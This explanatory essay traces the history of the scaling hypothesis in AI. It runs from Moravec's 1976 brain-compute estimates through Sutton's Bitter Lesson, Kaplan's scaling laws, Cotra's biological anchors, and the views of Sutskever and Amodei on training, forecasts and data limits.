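# How the scaling hypothesis developed, from the Bitter Lesson to Anthropic

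## What the scaling hypothesis claims and who stated it when

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that scaling up general learning methods is enough, or nearly enough, to produce general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do the range of intellectual work people can. Scaling up a method means using it to train larger models for longer, with more data and computing power. If the hypothesis is true, the remaining obstacles to general intelligence are mostly size and expense, and no new theory of the mind is needed first.

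The roboticist Hans Moravec argued for something close to this in 1976, but it remained a minority view for decades. In 2020, OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, showed with its language model GPT-3 that a much larger version of an existing design could do things the smaller version could not. Large companies adopted the hypothesis as a working assumption only after that. Several OpenAI researchers left and in 2021 founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is now one of the hypothesis's best-known defenders.

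### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights in older texts. In his January 2015 guest post *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, Ilya Sutskever defined learning as the search for the parameter values that give the best results on the training data. He co-founded OpenAI later that year.

*microgpt*, published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in February 2026, illustrates the terms on a very small scale. It trains a GPT-style language model (the kind behind ChatGPT) in 200 lines of code. The data are 32,000 first names, and the model has 4,192 parameters, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of the post. The model predicts each name one character at a time, with 27 possibilities at every point: the 26 letters and a marker for the edge of a name.

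Training starts from random parameters. At each step, the program takes one name and calculates, for every position, a probability for each of the 27 characters. It then compares those probabilities with the characters that actually come next. The loss measures how bad the predictions were. For a single character, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one. Guessing blindly among 27 characters gives a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3. For each of the 4,192 parameters, the program works out which direction of change would have lowered the loss and moves the parameter slightly that way. After 1,000 steps the loss is about 2.37, the same as guessing blindly among 11 characters. The model can now generate new names, and the walk-through *microgpt demystifying llms* gives "karia" as an example.

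Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter for every token of training text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A token is the unit of text a model reads, which in Karpathy's model is a single character. His model therefore needs roughly 25,000 operations per character. If a name with its marker averages seven characters, the whole run takes fewer than 200 million operations. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and the essayist Gwern Branwen puts its training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). That is about 3 × 10^23 operations, more than a million billion times as many as Karpathy's model. Karpathy calls everything beyond his 200 lines "just efficiency", which is a fair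 description of the algorithm but doesn't explain what a model gains from the extra size.

Large language models usually go through two stages of training. The first, pretraining, does what Karpathy's small program does, but with text from much of the internet instead of names. Nobody has to label this text, because the right answer is always the next word. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Amodei described both stages to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said some rewards are objective, as in mathematics and coding, while others depend on more subjective judgements. Before today's language models, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had used RL for the board game Go, and OpenAI had used it for the video game Dota.

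Developers want either stage to produce generalisation, or good performance on tasks that were not in training. Amodei recalled giving an early OpenAI model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. This was a rough linear regression on an example that was not in the model's training data.

### Four claims under one name

People often conflate four claims when they argue about scaling. Each claim goes further than the one before it, and some people accept one but not the next.

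The most modest claim is that general methods beat built-in human knowledge. Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over computer chess, Go, speech recognition and vision and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, was judging which research programmes succeed over decades. He gave no formula for how much a given increase in compute improves performance and no date for general intelligence. The methods he named were search and learning, not language models specifically. Patel, who had interviewed him, described him to Amodei as a sceptic about language models. Patel paraphrased the objection, though he was not sure Sutton would endorse his version: a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and custom-built practice environments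 to learn how to use Excel. If that is right, someone can believe in general methods and still think the laboratories are scaling the wrong one.

That loss falls predictably with scale is a narrower claim and a much more exact one. For models limited only by their size, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the formula

L = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N_c a constant. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so it falls by five per cent. A similar formula for compute has an exponent of 0.050, which means that ten times the compute, spent in the best way, lowers the loss by about eleven per cent. The fit for model size held over six orders of magnitude. These are statements about prediction error, and the researchers did not present them as anything more. They left it to later work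 to find out whether a lower loss would bring better performance on the language tasks people care about. They also expected the curves to flatten at some point, because no model can predict natural language perfectly.

The LessWrong essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, written after GPT-3, set out the enthusiasts' argument, which starts from the premise that loss will keep falling, but still predicted that larger models would be useful without being "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. That forecast has aged badly, since Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code. Still, there was a real gap between the claim that loss would fall and the claim that models would become more intelligent, and Gwern, who was on the other side of the argument, admitted it. In a question-and-answer passage in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he asked what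 scaled-up models would learn and replied that he did not know and knew of nobody who did.

The scaling hypothesis proper is the claim that scale is enough for general intelligence. In what Gwern called the "strong" version, once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks of that design, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. He contrasted this with a "weak" version, which he attributed to DeepMind, in which researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, with each piece roughly like a part of the brain, and use compute to search for them.

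Much the same disagreement had come up in 1976, when Hans Moravec argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that a lack of computing power was a main reason for AI's disappointing progress. He estimated that the computers of the day had about a millionth of the processing ability of intelligent nervous systems. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy saw no guarantee that existing ideas would reach human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power, but he allowed that the shortest path might well include the million-fold increase Moravec was asking for.

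The last claim is that general intelligence will arrive by a certain date. This depends on how much compute is enough, how fast it gets cheaper, and whether anyone will pay for it, none of which the scaling hypothesis specifies. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed his own successive estimates. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble the necessary computing power in about ten years; by the mid-1980s he expected it in an affordable machine by about 2020 or 2030. His reasons for thinking that computing power mattered had not changed. He had revised his estimate of the brain's computing power, but most of the delay came from funding and machines that did not materialise.

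Sutskever, by contrast, gives no date. In December 2024, as Nukta's *Smarter AI will become more unpredictable, ChatGPT creator says* (2024) reported, he warned that existing training methods would be limited by the finite amount of data on the internet. In the same talk, quoted on CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on superintelligence*, he predicted systems radically different from today's and added that he was not saying how or when. Amodei does give dates. He told Patel he was 90 per cent confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. He also had a hunch, which does not follow from his views on scaling, that it would take only one to three years, but he described that as "more like a 50/50 thing".

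### The main texts by date

Moravec revisited his forecast in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), using two more decades of hardware prices. Sutskever began arguing publicly for large networks in his talk on *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), a paper on machine translation.

| Date | Text or event | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| May 1976 | Moravec, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* | Computers fall short of the brain by a factor of a million; engineers could close the gap in a decade |
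| March 1998 | Moravec, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* | AI improves at the pace of its hardware; cheap machines will match the brain in the 2020s |
| 2014 onwards | Sutskever, talks | A large enough network with enough data will succeed |
| 2017, by Amodei's dating | Amodei, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", as he described it to Patel | A few ingredients such as compute and data matter; clever techniques matter little |
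| 13 March 2019 | Sutton, *The Bitter Lesson* | General methods that use computation win in the long run |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* | Loss follows power laws in model size, data and compute |
| 28 May 2020 | Gwern, *The Scaling Hypothesis* | GPT-3 is evidence that scale may be enough |
| 2021 | Founding of Anthropic | Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and other former OpenAI staff set up their own laboratory |

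Two of these dates need qualifying. The bibliographic entry for Branwen (2020), *The scaling hypothesis*, gives 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper appeared according to his follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. But he kept adding to the essay, and in one passage he looks back on GPT-3 from three months later. Amodei's memo is harder to date. He told Patel that he has held the hypothesis since 2017, and also that GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's series, "had just come out" when he wrote it down. GPT-1 came out in 2018, so his memory may be off by a year.

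Amodei's memo came before Sutton's essay on either dating, so the essay can't have been the source of what Amodei calls basically the same hypothesis. It would therefore be wrong to say that Sutton drew the lesson, OpenAI then measured it and Anthropic built a company on it. Sutton is also unlikely to have taken anything from the memo, because it was an internal document.

Others came to similar views from their own experiments. Andrew Ng, who started the Google Brain research team, recalls in the letter *Focus on the future, learn from the past* that a chart from his Stanford group convinced him. The chart, which he presented in 2010, showed a range of models all improving as they grew. An essay reposted by New Savanna (2026) describes a later change of mind. Its author had spent months at Oxford designing specialised vision architectures when a simple system with far more pretraining compute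 beat them in early 2021. He came across Moravec's 1976 text only afterwards.

There were also links between these people. Gwern credits both Moravec and Sutskever, and Amodei and his co-authors on the scaling-laws paper thank Sutskever for comments on drafts. From the record, it looks more as if several people, some of them in the same building, reached a similar conclusion than as if one person passed it down to the others.

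These authors use similar vocabulary, but they differ in what they wanted to scale, what evidence they had, what result they predicted, and when they expected it. Moravec used "power" to mean the speed of a running machine, which he compared with a nervous system at work, whereas Kaplan and colleagues counted the total operations used in training. Sutskever in 2015 wanted large networks and large labelled datasets, and called learning without labels "completely mysterious"; pretraining on unlabelled text later became the basis of the GPT models. The evidence includes an estimate of what the retina computes, the history of computer chess, fitted curves, and samples of GPT-3's writing. Kaplan and colleagues predicted a number, the loss, while Gwern was writing about general intelligence. Moravec gave years for his forecasts in both 1976 and 1998, but Sutton gave none.

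## Moravec's forecast from the computing power of the brain

The PDP-10, the computer Hans Moravec used at Stanford in 1976, needed at least ten seconds to apply one simple filter to a picture 256 points square. At that rate, a picture of a million points would take 160 seconds. To compare this with human sight, Moravec assumed that the eye handles about ten images a second, each of a million points, and that the visual cortex applies about a thousand such filters to each image, or 10 billion point-by-point operations a second. By this estimate, the PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow. He also made a cruder estimate from the whole nervous system, with 40 billion neurons that could each switch on or off a thousand times a second, and again found the computer millions of times too slow.

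He argued that this gap led researchers to spend their time looking for programs that needed very little computation, even where they had no evidence that such programs existed. He compared this to designing the best possible aeroplane from first principles. With a strong enough engine, builders could instead get a clumsy machine into the air and improve it from experience, since "with enough power anything will fly". In AI, more computing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment.

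Moravec expected computers to match the brain's computing power soon. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and he thought the boom in microprocessors would make it fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. In 1976 a thousand dollars bought a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. He expected the same money to buy the equivalent of a million of these machines ten years later, which he estimated would be enough to match a person.

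Besides his general doubts, McCarthy raised a specific objection in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. McCarthy called this "simply false" and used Moravec's own numbers to argue against it. Applying a thousand filters to a picture at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If he had a method and lacked only speed, he could have shown it working slowly on one picture. This seems right about anyone who already has a method, but at two days per picture, someone still looking for one has time for very few failed attempts. Moravec later relied on that second point to defend his forecast.

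### The retina as a yardstick

For his 1998 estimate, Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand its job fairly well, and programmers had written software that does something similar. As Moravec described it, the retina detects edges and motion in a million patches of the image, one for each fibre of the optic nerve, and does so about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. He measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

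Retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS

Brain: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

Moravec used a factor of 100,000 because the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. His total is 10^14 instructions per second, or 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he was estimating what an efficient program would need to do the same job as a large group of neurons, by any method.

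Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. The two figures agree if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. Moravec found this plausible, but he hadn't measured it, and a tenth or a hundredth would have seemed about as plausible. The chess comparison therefore does little to narrow the estimate.

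Other people's estimates varied widely. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the cortex have different structures. He instead estimated that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which implies 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's total was too small, but his neuron count implies that it was too large. He also made an estimate from the links between small columns of cells in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, at least 1,000 times his neuron-based figure. Moravec defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones, but he admitted that the retina might be unusually efficient or inefficient for brain tissue.

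A hundredfold error in the brain estimate would move the forecast by only about ten years if computer power at a given price doubles every 18 months, because a factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings.

### Two dates, for the hardware and for the abilities

Moravec also had to explain why AI had gained so little from decades of rapid improvement in computers. He argued that although general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout because laboratories bought ever cheaper machines. Their machines cost a few million dollars each in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 a few years later. After 1990 the power available to a program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Chess was the main visible exception because computer companies kept lending chess programmers their best machines. Chess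 programs improved from very weak play in the 1950s to world-champion level.

Moravec assumed that a machine with human abilities would make economic sense once its "brain" cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. Going from 500 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings, which would be complete by about 2016 at the fastest rate, 2024 at the middle rate, and 2033 at the slowest. Moravec wrote that home computers would reach that capacity before 2030.

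That date is for hardware. He expected machines to take up to another half century, or until about 2048, to match the hardest human skills, such as movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives two more of his dates for human-level AI: in 1988, the year of his book *Mind Children*, he predicted 2010, and in 1999 he predicted 2040. The 2010 date looks more like a date for supercomputers than for cheap machines, since in 1998 he still expected the largest supercomputers to have more than enough power within ten years.

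He didn't think anyone would use them for AI. David Villa, another commentator, asked why nobody would spend $20 million on a machine that could match a person. Moravec replied that it would take hundreds of millions at least and that too few people saw a need for it. He preferred to keep "hacking patiently" until the power became cheap. His assumption that nobody would pay for such a machine sooner turned out to be one of his worst. Companies did not wait for the thousand-dollar machine, and how much they would pay for data centres became one of the main variables in later forecasts.

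### Whether methods follow the hardware

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that Moravec's examples of steady progress (chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition) came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processing power was the obstacle. They worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. Progress on such problems need not keep pace with hardware. Wlodzislaw Duch, a specialist in computational intelligence, added that Japan's fifth-generation project had also advertised the speed of its machines, in logical inferences per second, and that not much had come of it. He regarded speed as one necessary condition among several.

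Moravec replied that people find methods by trial and error, and that cheap computing makes the trials affordable. He estimated that evolution had produced intelligence in no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments", and said that engineers had already repeated much of its work. In an example he gave Hanson, 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, each researcher and each computer costs $100,000 a year, and the price of computing halves annually. Their machines reach human-level power in year 20. If the funders dismiss all but ten researchers and spend the savings on supercomputers, the machines reach it in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make enough attempts in that time, because many discoveries depend on luck, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

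Hanson answered that this was only the start of a model, because it left out how many attempts would be needed, what each would cost, and how the number of attempts depends on researchers and machines. He had found the argument's weak point, since a forecaster can use hardware prices to estimate when a search becomes affordable, but not how long it will take. *Early retirement*, an essay on the Foresight Institute's site, describes what might happen if the search takes much longer. By the time someone found the missing method, the computing power to run a human mind would already be cheap and plentiful, and AI would improve very suddenly.

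The evidence from Moravec's own field was mixed. Programs that read printed text supported his forecast. In the late 1980s, on machines of about 10 MIPS, the good ones used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples, and the best later ones learned everything that way. The better method arrived when computers became powerful enough to run it, and Sutton later based the Bitter Lesson on the same fall in the price of computation. Robots, however, fell behind Moravec's schedule. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade to make reptile-like competence possible. By 1998 AI programs had about 500 times the computing power they had in 1990, but he had postponed his forecast for lizard-like robots to 2010.

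Moravec also favoured a different approach from neural nets, the method that eventually scaled. In his reply to Sandberg, he said that ways of organising control and learning that were "more situation-specialized than neural nets" seemed much better for robots. McCarthy's doubt also persisted. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), that when he entered AI in late 2014, everyone was still saying that they lacked the necessary algorithms and did not know how to match the human brain.

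### From running a brain to training one

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same approach. According to the AI Futures Project, both used the number of operations per second that the brain performs to predict, around 2000, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in the late 2020s. Legg has said that Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him that computing power and the quantity of data, which Moravec's calculation did not include, would both grow exponentially for decades.

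Legg's forecast has hardly changed since. In 2009, his most likely year for AGI was about 2025 and his average was about 2028, according to AIgazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline*. More recently, he gave a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. By this he means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also do things such as develop new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

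All these forecasts concern the speed needed to run a mind that already exists. Training one takes far more computation. A machine doing 10^14 operations a second, Moravec's figure for the brain, would need about a hundred years to train GPT-3. Moravec anticipated part of this in 1998, when he predicted that factories would train robots on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own processors and then copy the results into each machine. But he left the computation needed for that training out of his forecast.

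In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, put the brain's computing power at the centre of a draft report on "biological anchors", or estimates from biology of how much compute advanced AI would take. She was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defined as AI with at least as large an effect as the industrial revolution. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky (2021) explained the main idea in *Forecasting transformative AI*, writing that the cost of training a model depends on its size and on the complexity of the tasks it learns.

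Cotra used an estimate of the brain's computation to set the size of a model that might match a person. She then used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples a model of that size would need. She tried example lengths from seconds to years, because a model that learns to plan may have to work for a long time before anyone can tell whether it did well. From these she calculated the total number of operations needed for training, and compared it with the number a developer could afford in each future year, given hardware prices, willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress.

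She repeated this with several anchors and took a weighted average. The most extreme anchor used all the computation done by animal nervous systems during evolution. Her median date was about 2050, with a 10 per cent chance by 2031 according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, mainly because she had set a lower threshold. AI that automated most AI research would be enough, since it could then speed up everything else.

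Some of the inputs were very loose. Cotra assumed that the AI methods of 2020 were two to three orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, based partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph pointed out, in a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020.

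The forecast's largest known error was in algorithmic progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander found that Cotra had badly underestimated it, though she had come close on spending and the price of computing. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of nearly 70 per cent a year. She expected slower progress on transformative AI and assumed about 30 per cent. The later figure for leading models was about 200 per cent, which means efficiency tripled every year.

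Together with the growth in physical compute, this meant that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 implied by Cotra's assumptions. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. Tom Davidson had published an extended version of Cotra's model in 2023, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put the newer figures into it, it gave 2030.

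This result supports Moravec's approach but also shows that it left out progress in methods, which he had expected to follow the hardware and had never measured separately. Correcting for methods brought the date forward by more than a decade, with no change needed to the estimate of the brain's computing power. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Cotra's report, argued that some advances in method would be too abrupt to count as a steady gain in efficiency. Alexander illustrates this objection with Moravec's own favourite example, the aeroplane, which became possible to build only between 1900 and 1920. Alexander judged that no such abrupt advance had occurred by early 2026.

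The AI Futures Project says the brain-based forecasts have a "surprisingly good track record" compared with what most people expected at the time. This is generous to Moravec, because the dates he forecast in 1976 and 1988 both passed without human-level AI. The group no longer bases its own forecasts on the brain and instead extrapolates from how AI models perform on tests.

### Amodei's comparison with synapses

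Amodei gave up on the comparison with the brain for much the same reason. He had read Kurzweil by 2005 and thought AI was still far off. In August 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel asked him whether it was worrying that models needed so much more data than people do. Amodei said that models were two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the brain, counting a model's parameters against the brain's synapses, or connections between neurons. GPT-3 fits this estimate, since the 100 trillion synapses that Moravec assumed are nearly 600 times its 175 billion parameters.

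But models also train on three to four orders of magnitude more data than people take in as words. Amodei estimated that a person meets hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, while a model's training data contains hundreds of billions to trillions. If models worked like brains, he would not expect a smaller one to need more data and still do so many of the same things. He suggested that images might account for part of the difference, since people take in far more through their eyes than through words, but he called the mismatch a mystery and compared it to the experiments that nineteenth-century physics could not explain.

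He gives the comparison very little weight. He told Patel that he had thought in biological terms five or six years earlier, which would be around the time of his memo on compute, but that almost all of that evidence had since become redundant because people can now test how far a model is from human ability. He did not think the difference in sample efficiency mattered as long as scaling continued. McCarthy might have drawn the opposite conclusion, since a brain that learns language from a thousandth of the data may be using a method that nobody has found yet.

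## Sutskever's claim that models "just want to learn"

Amodei's confidence in scaling came from his own experiments and from a remark by Ilya Sutskever that changed how he understood them. He told Patel the story in August 2023. In late 2014 he had joined Baidu, the Chinese search company, on a team that Andrew Ng was building. He was new to machine learning, and his job was to make the best speech recogniser he could. The team had plenty of data and GPUs, the graphics chips that researchers use to train neural networks. Amodei tried adding layers to the network, training it for longer, and adding data while repeating each example less often. The results improved in a very regular way. He didn't know this was unusual or suppose it held for anything except speech.

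Amodei met Sutskever "just before OpenAI started". He remembers that one of the first things Sutskever told him was "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei compared this to a Zen koan. He took it to mean that the pattern he had seen at Baidu was general, and by 2017 he had found it in Dota and robotics. He saw the usual improvement in robotics within the data that existed, although many people thought the field was a counterexample because robots produce so little data.

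The remark therefore dates from about 2015, before Amodei worked at OpenAI. According to a profile of Amodei by Big Technology, both men attended the dinner in Menlo Park, California, that led to OpenAI's founding. Amodei was unsure about the new organisation, spent ten months at Google instead, and joined OpenAI in 2016. The famous wording comes from Amodei's memory of the conversation about eight years later. Theac­companying explanation is also his. He said that models will learn if people give them good data and enough room and don't "condition them badly numerically". His memo on compute has a similar list.

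### What "wanting to learn" means in training

A network has no wishes. Taken literally, the remark is about gradient descent, the method by which Karpathy's small program adjusted its 4,192 parameters. Each step follows the rule

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η for the size of the step. As long as the slope is not zero and the step is small enough, the loss on the training data goes down. The rule contains nothing about speech, pictures or grammar. If a large network fails to learn a task, someone who accepts Sutskever's view will first look for whatever is getting in the way, before concluding that the task needs a special theory.

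No one has proved that this must work. Gradient descent could stop at a poor solution from which every small change increases the loss, and for a long time many researchers expected it to. Sutskever was betting that large networks rarely get stuck like this in practice.

Two of the obstacles are easy to understand. A network that trains on wrong labels will learn the wrong labels, and one with 4,192 parameters will not learn French however long it trains. Bad numerical conditioning is less obvious, but a loss with only two parameters is enough to show it:

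L = ½(1000x² + y²)

Each step multiplies x by (1 − 1000η) and y by (1 − η). If η is above 0.002, x grows at every step and training diverges. Just below that limit, y shrinks by only 0.2 per cent a step and takes about 350 steps to halve. If the loss were ½(x² + y²) instead, a single step with η = 1 would reach the minimum. Someone who stopped the first run after 50 steps might conclude that the model could not learn y, when the only problem was that the loss was much steeper in x than in y.

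Sutskever had worked on this kind of problem. In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (2013), he and three colleagues, including his doctoral supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, trained deep networks that researchers had thought needed much more elaborate methods. They carefully chose the scale of the random starting values and used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

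The slogan is hard to disprove because someone can always blame a failure on an obstacle nobody has found yet. Amodei did something like this in 2023, when Patel asked how he would explain a plateau in scaling. He said he would be very surprised by one that had nothing to do with the architecture, but in that case he would suspect the loss. A few rare tokens matter enormously in a difficult program, and when a model learns to predict every token, most of the training may go toward the surface of the text. Sutskever defended this way of thinking in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel. He said a researcher needs a "top-down belief" about what has to work, because an experiment that seems to refute a good idea may only contain a bug. This is reasonable advice for choosing what to work on, but it means the evidence for the slogan has to come from actual successes.

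### AlexNet, translation and a guarantee of success

The first big success was AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Sutskever built with Alex Krizhevsky and Hinton at the University of Toronto. It had 60 million parameters and trained for five to six days on two GPUs, using 1.2 million labelled photographs. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a program got a picture wrong if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. AlexNet got 15.3 per cent of the pictures wrong, and the runner-up got 26.2 per cent wrong.

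Networks like this had existed since the 1980s, and much of the three researchers' contribution was to remove obstacles. They used a simpler function in each artificial neuron, which made training several times faster, and switched off neurons at random during training to stop the network from just memorising its examples. In their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), they also predicted that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results.

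Hinton was slower to accept the general point. In a 2024 interview with Joel Hellermark, the founder of the software company Sana, he recalled that Sutskever used to preach that a bigger network would work better. Hinton had thought this was "a bit of a cop-out" and that they would need new ideas as well. He now considers Sutskever basically right, though he says new ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helped a lot. Hinton had spent decades on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them, so his doubts suggest how unusual Sutskever's position was.

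In 2014 Sutskever, by then at Google, tried the same approach on translation with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Their network read an English sentence one word at a time, compressed it into a fixed list of numbers, and produced a French sentence from that list. It had no built-in grammar or dictionary of phrases. Together, five such networks scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 33.3 for a conventional phrase-based system. Each added layer noticeably improved the predictions.

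A trick with word order best illustrates the slogan. When the researchers fed in the English sentences backwards, the score of a single network rose from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversing a sentence adds no information, but it puts the first English words right next to the first French words. Gradient descent can then find the connection between them more easily, which makes the rest of the sentence easier to learn.

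In his talk on this work at the end of 2014, Sutskever concluded that a very big network with a very big dataset guarantees success. Like Moravec, he argued from the brain, but in a different way. Biological neurons are slow, so when a person recognises a face in a tenth of a second, the signal can pass through only about ten stages. A big enough network with ten layers should therefore be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, once training has found the right parameters.

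This was a much narrower promise than general intelligence. It covered only quick tasks for which someone had already collected the right answers.

### The emails of 2016 and 2017

In private, Sutskever was more cautious in those years than in the talk. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, suggested to him in February 2016 that linking many deep networks together was key to the right approach. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, Sutskever answered that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". He added that computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell. He thought large clusters of machines were well worth having but mattered less than talented people. He wrote this only a few months after his remark to Amodei, so he can hardly have meant that remark as a claim that size alone would be enough.

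By June 2017 he had changed his mind about the clusters. He told Musk that 95 per cent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. In his view, large clusters had until recently given laboratories little advantage because they only allowed more experiments at once, so universities could keep up with Google. Now engineers could combine hundreds of processors to run one experiment a hundred times larger than a single machine could manage in similar time. OpenAI's Dota project was already using more than a thousand processor cores per experiment for the simplified two-player game, and he expected the full five-against-five game to need experiments at least ten times bigger.

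A month later he set out the whole argument, writing that the oldest and simplest ideas about neural networks "were right all along" and had only needed modern hardware. He argued that breakthroughs usually came from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments and choose a bigger model if training takes less time. The speed of the hardware therefore limits what they can discover. He compared computers to particle accelerators, saying that physics is more than building accelerators, but no amount of cleverness will help if the accelerator is too small. He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible.

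The same email lists ideas that were still missing. Researchers did not know how to make a system use what it had learned about one thing to learn another, be curious, look for deep causes as a scientist does, or cope with situations unlike its training. Most of these problems concern generalisation. Sutskever was confident that enough hardware would lead people to the right algorithms, much as Moravec had told Hanson that cheap computing would make the trials possible. He thought this could happen within two to four years of experiments on the machines he expected by about 2021.

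His shorter-term forecasts give some idea of how far to trust that confidence. He expected that within three years robotics would be completely solved, AI would prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and chatbots would be convincing. GPT-3 arguably met the chatbot forecast in time. The theorem and competition results took roughly five years longer than he predicted, and robotics is still not completely solved.

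### From scaling back to research

Ten years after the translation paper, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave it a "Test of Time" award. In his acceptance speech on 13 December 2024, Sutskever said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development*, 2024). He saw data as the limit, since computing power was still growing. By then he had left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company that planned to build only a safe superintelligence.

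Sutskever's 2014 guarantee had required a very big dataset, so he could announce a shortage of data without retracting the guarantee. He also showed a chart of brain mass against body mass, in which most mammals fall along one line while humans and their extinct relatives follow a steeper one. He offered this as a precedent for finding a different thing to scale. The think tank CFG's *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall* likewise read his doubts as applying to pretraining. It quoted his remark from the same period that "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever" and pointed to rapid gains from later stages of training.

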